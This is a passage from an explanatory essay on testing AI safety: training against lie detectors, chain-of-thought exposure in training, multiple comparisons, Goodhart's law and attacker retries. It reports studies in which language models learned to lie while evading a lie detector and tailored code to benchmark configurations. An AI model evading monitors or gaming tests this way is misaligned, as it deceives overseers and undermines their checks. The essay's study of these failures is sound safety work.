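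Training against a safety check doesn't always teach evasion. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. In their setup, a truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught was worth −1, and a lie that it missed was worth 2. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

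2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than 1 if the detector catches more than a third of lies. Honesty is then a better strategy than lying at random, but a model that learns which lies the detector misses can do better still.

Whether the models learned to evade the lie detector depended on how they were trained. With reinforcement learning, where a model tries out its own answers, some models lied more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. Others became honest when the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty was strong enough. A method that learns from a fixed set of answers, and so explores less, kept the lying rate below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy. Cundy and Gleave could tell the honest models from the evasive ones because they had a separate judge that compared each answer with the facts in the prompt. A developer with only the lie detector would see few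 detected lies from either kind of model.

Training on a test therefore doesn't always destroy the test's value, but the developer needs another test to find out whether it did in a given case.

### When developers can afford only one try

Discarding failed models is expensive if each one takes a full training run. In the example with independent methods, developers would need between five and six runs on average to get a pass. If a company can afford only one run and will release the model whatever its score, keeping the test out of training provides no protection. The company should use the test in training if that makes the model more likely to be aligned.

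The choice is harder for a company that would hold back a failed model. Suppose training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but every model then passes. With one training run, the company has a 30% chance of releasing an aligned model and a 70% chance of releasing a misaligned one. If it saves the test until training is finished, it has a 9% chance of releasing each kind and will most likely release nothing. Training on the test makes an aligned release more likely but increases the chance of a misaligned release by much more, so the better policy depends on how much worse it is to release a misaligned model than to release nothing.

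Developers with several tests can use some in training and keep others for the final check. That check is most useful if models that have learned to evade the training tests still tend to fail it. Tests with different names may share a blind spot, and results from Chen and colleagues suggest that developers can't easily predict how far an improvement on one test will carry over to another.

### Keeping a test out of training

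Anthropic describes a division of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. When staff find a subtle problem through an audit or by monitoring real use, they build a simple test that reproduces it and try fixes against that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source that resembles neither the test nor the audit. Staff keep the audits and monitoring as a final check, and don't train the model on them or try successive fixes against them. Anthropic also accepts part of the multiple comparisons argument, warning that frequent changes in response to a test can cause overfitting even if the model never trains on it.

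The audits aren't completely separate from training, because their findings still influence how the company trains its models. If the company runs the same audits on later models, it is reusing them adaptively, though far more slowly than an automated search would. Anthropic judges that there is a low risk that Claude Mythos Preview overfitted to its alignment tests.

A developer can also train on a safety check by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic meant to keep the chain of thought away from the programs that assign rewards, but a technical error exposed it to them in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error also affected two earlier models.

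Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that this was at least the second such incident and argues that repeated mistakes make a company's safety assessments less trustworthy. It also acknowledges that Anthropic disclosed the errors and relied little on the chain of thought in its risk report. Redwood Research suggests that staff could have found the error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward programs received. At an exposure rate of 8%, 100 examples would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one exposed chain of thought. An earlier error affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

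## When does correcting for breadth fail to help?

Corrections for breadth work because a lucky result rarely repeats. They don't help when a misleading result has a lasting cause, such as a bug in the scoring program or a weakness in a safeguard, because the same result will appear again on fresh data.

### A lucky score and a scoring bug

Suppose a company has a program that answers 70% of questions correctly. To find a better one, the company tries 1,000 altered versions on 400 test questions. If none of the changes matters and luck affects each version independently, the best version will score about 77%. On 400 new questions, its score will fall to about 70%.

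Now suppose the scoring program has a bug and counts blank answers as correct. The search finds a version that leaves blank a quarter of the questions it would have got wrong. This version also scores about 77%, and does so again on new questions, although it still answers only 70% correctly.

A larger test reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of the bug. With 4,000 questions, luck would raise the best score by only about 2 points, but the bug would still add 7.5 points, easily enough to pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 versions. The correction works as intended, since this version really does score higher, but it is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of accuracy.

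### A false promise that survives new data

Fresh data can also fail to expose an error when the scoring has no bug. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example, restated here in terms of a drug. The benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. Researchers give patients random doses, collect unlimited data and fit a straight line that starts at zero. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes. But it keeps rising up to the maximum dose, so the researchers recommend a dose of 1 and predict a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is 0.

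In general, if the benefit peaks at y_max at a dose of t₀, the line predicts

(1 + t₀) × y_max / 2

for the maximum dose. Moving the peak closer to 1 makes the average error as small as anyone likes, while the false promise grows slightly. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a line fitted to the other half is the same line. The average error is small because few patients received a dose above 0.99, but picking the dose with the best prediction leads straight to that range. Giving one patient the maximum dose would expose the error, because the outcome doesn't depend on the line.

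A more flexible model doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a personal trait helps refugees find work equally in two cities, but nearly all the refugees in the data went to one of them. A common fitting method that keeps the model's coefficients small will attribute half the benefit to the trait itself and half to having the trait in that city. The model then predicts a gain from sending people with little of the trait to the other city, although the true gain is zero. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model can represent the truth exactly.

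They also simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations, using data in which no assignment could raise overall employment. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used the models to place another 1,000. When they estimated the benefit from the models' own predictions, employment appeared to rise by around 60%. This method is common. Of 55 sampled papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model's predictions.

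An alternative is inverse probability weighting. It uses only the refugees who went, by chance, to the location the algorithm recommends, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. Because it relies on real outcomes, it avoids the model's errors. But with 43 locations, few refugees match, so the estimate is very noisy.

The simulation doesn't show that matching real refugees fails. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied inverse probability weighting to the real data behind an earlier claim of employment gains. They estimated a gain of 14.2 percentage points, close to the model's 13.2, and concluded that the original claim was not inflated. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 28.8, so this estimate alone can't rule out a much smaller gain. On newer data, the weighted estimate was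 4.3 points and the model's was 8.4. Most of their other estimates were statistically significant, but many of these combined real outcomes with predictions to reduce noise.

### Programs that recognise their test

An automated search can exploit the limits of a test even if nobody intends it to. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up programs for graphics chips on 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it if it ran faster on a few measured configurations, such as particular input sizes. Gallego then tested the final program on a configuration the search had never measured.

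Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the program was no more than 2% faster on the held-out configuration, or gave wrong answers there. Gallego traced the causes with the help of an AI auditor.

| Why the gain didn't carry over | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| Tuned for the measured configurations and neglected others | 9 |
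| Gave wrong answers on a configuration the search never ran | 2 |
| Used a method that suited only the measured sizes or data | 3 |
| Had no room to improve on the held-out configuration | 2 |

The last two programs were harmless, so 14 of the 53 gains (26%) were misleading. In one cryptography task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case". The program became about eight times faster on the measured configurations but ran at 90% of its original speed on degree 3. Repeating the measurements would only have confirmed the eightfold gain. When Gallego reran the whole search, Opus found a different shortcut, and the program again lost about a tenth of its speed on degree 3.

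A simple text search for code that tests configuration values found the explicit shortcuts, but it missed a program that had no such code and ran at a third of its original speed on the held-out configuration. Checking for correct answers on that configuration caught the two faulty programs. All nine neglectful programs passed that check, but measuring their speed on the same configuration exposed them.

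A held-out test also has to be hard to guess. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and four of the resulting programs contained code written for it. All four passed the final test, so the 30% failure rate understates how often programs were tailored to their test. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the leaked details, and the shortcuts that depended on the leak disappeared when the details were removed. In one case, the program written with the leak passed with a 2.3-fold gain, while the one written without it ran at 68% of the original speed. The exact rates are uncertain because the experiment used one type of chip and mostly one run per task and model.

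### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types. The remedies below come from Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Type | How the proxy fails | Example | Suggested remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
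| Regressional | The proxy includes noise, so a high score is partly luck | The best of 1,000 equally good versions | Check the winner with a measure whose errors are independent |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal breaks down at unusual values | The maximum dose | Avoid scores far outside the range where the proxy was learned |
| Causal | An action raises the proxy but not the goal | A teacher who changes students' grades | Check that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it |
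| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | Keep the proxy secret, though this probably won't stop a superintelligent adversary |

A breadth correction addresses the regressional type, as do held-out data whose errors are independent of those in the original test. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this type is the easiest to beat, because a Bayesian estimate can allow for the noise. The scoring bug is closer to the causal type. So is an example from Gao and colleagues, in which a reward model favours long answers because good answers tended to be long.

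The boundaries between the types are loose. Gallego's programs resemble the cobra example, since the search rewarded measured speed and the models found an easy way to produce it, but no model needed a hostile goal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial type is too broad and doubts that the regressional type belongs under Goodhart's law. If the regressional type doesn't belong, a breadth correction doesn't address any form of Goodhart's law.

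Pursuing a flawed proxy too far can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that which of these happens depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed, in particular on how often very large gaps occur. A wide search is more likely to find these rare cases, so a proxy that works well on average can still lead to a very bad choice.

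### When the searcher is an attacker

A journal can refuse to publish a scientist's result until it meets a stricter threshold, but nobody can hold an attacker to one. If one prompt in 100,000 gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the attacker can use those instructions and ignore the other 99,999 attempts.

The defender has to meet the stricter threshold instead, which means applying the Bonferroni correction to the safeguard. By the union bound, if each attempt has at most a 0.01/N chance of success, the chance that any of N attempts succeeds is at most 1%.

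The defender often doesn't know the number of attempts, N. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a safeguard, the safeguard will probably hold for 1,000 attempts but will almost certainly fail within 10 million.

A researcher can correct for an unknown number of tests by using a significance threshold of 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, because these thresholds never add up to more than 5%. A safeguard, however, doesn't become stricter with each attempt to bypass it unless someone keeps improving it.

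### One failure in a billion uses

Statistical tests usually tolerate a small error rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, suggests that developers may well be satisfied with one misclassification in 10,000 cases. That rate is reasonable for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it would produce 100,000 errors over a billion uses. If a single error could help someone start an epidemic, developers would want none.

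Suppose they accept a 1% chance of any failure in a billion independent uses. The failure rate per use can then be at most

p = 1 − 0.99^(1/1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100 billion

By the rule of three, confirming this would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, or 300 for every intended use. At 1,000 per second, the tests would take more than nine years, and the system would have to stay the same throughout.

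Aircraft engineers have faced the same problem. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that receives one input per minute and must fail less than once in a billion hours. It can fail on no more than 1.67 in 100 billion inputs, which is close to the rate for the AI system. Flight controls often receive ten inputs per second, so their permitted failure rate per input is far lower. If such a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, engineers testing a single copy would expect to wait over a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

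### Repairing what testing finds

When testing finds a real flaw rather than a false positive to discard, developers can fix it, and each fix makes the system safer unless it introduces another flaw. They then need to know how likely users are to encounter a kind of failure that testing missed.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to put an upper limit on the probability that a future session will contain a new kind of failure. Suppose a developer wants to show that this probability is below 10%. In the simplest version, an imaginary bettor starts with one dollar. Each session multiplies the money by 1.1 if it contains no new kind of failure and by 0.1 if it does. If new kinds still appear in at least 10% of sessions, the bettor can't expect to make money. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence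 at the 5% level that the probability has fallen below 10%.

Many new failures at the start would nearly bankrupt the bettor, so the full method averages over bettors who start at different times and bet different amounts. The developer can check the result after every session and stop once the limit is low enough.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of an unseen kind of failure was below 10%, although at most about 21% of sessions contained any failure. That guarantee is useful for ordinary mistakes, but 10% is far above one in 100 billion. The method also assumes that test sessions resemble future use or differ from it in a known way, whereas attackers look for situations that the tests left out.

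Repair slows as the remaining flaws become rarer. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. Extending this trend, they estimated that the system with one input per minute would need about 17 repairs. Finding the last flaw alone would take 42 years, even if tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal use.

Jones and colleagues used the riskiest queries in a test to predict failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries, which could let developers fix some flaws before they cause harm. But such a forecast depends on the observed trend continuing, and Butler and Finelli warn that a method that works at ordinary failure rates may not work at extremely low ones.

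### Limits, independent checks and structural arguments

Developers can also limit the number of attempts, for example by blocking accounts that repeatedly try to get around a safeguard. Cutting a million attempts to 1,000 would reduce the chance of breaking the one-in-a-million safeguard from 63% to 0.1%. But attackers can open new accounts, and once one finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. Developers can't apply the same limit to a billion ordinary uses without giving up most of the system's value.

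Developers can more easily limit their own searches. Gallego calculated how many test configurations a ten-round search would need to keep the measured score from exceeding the true score by more than a tenth of the scale, with 95% confidence. It would need about 530 if the only feedback was whether each new program beat the current best, and about 67,000 if the feedback was full scores. The experiment had used three configurations. This guarantee requires configurations drawn at random from the intended range of use, so it wouldn't protect against a bug that affects the whole range.

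A check is most useful if it doesn't share the proxy's error. If a scoring program counts blank answers as correct, a person who reads the answers would notice. But two checks may still miss the same errors, as reward models trained on the same comparisons often do.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and researchers ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Showing that two checks almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing directly that the combined system almost never fails.

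A structural argument avoids this sampling problem by showing that a system's design makes a failure impossible. An agent that has no permission to delete a database can't delete it, however many prompts an attacker tries. If its developers are 99% sure that nobody can get around the permissions, they can put the chance of any deletion at 1% or less, whether people use the agent a thousand times or a billion. But the 99% is a judgement about the system's design and can't come from counting successful tests.

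Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. Experiments can't establish whether it is better than other methods at extremely low failure rates, so engineers must rely on extrapolation or another kind of reasoning. Structural arguments about what a language model writes are also harder to make. Developers can remove its access to a database, but a proof that it will never write anything harmful would need a precise definition of harm.
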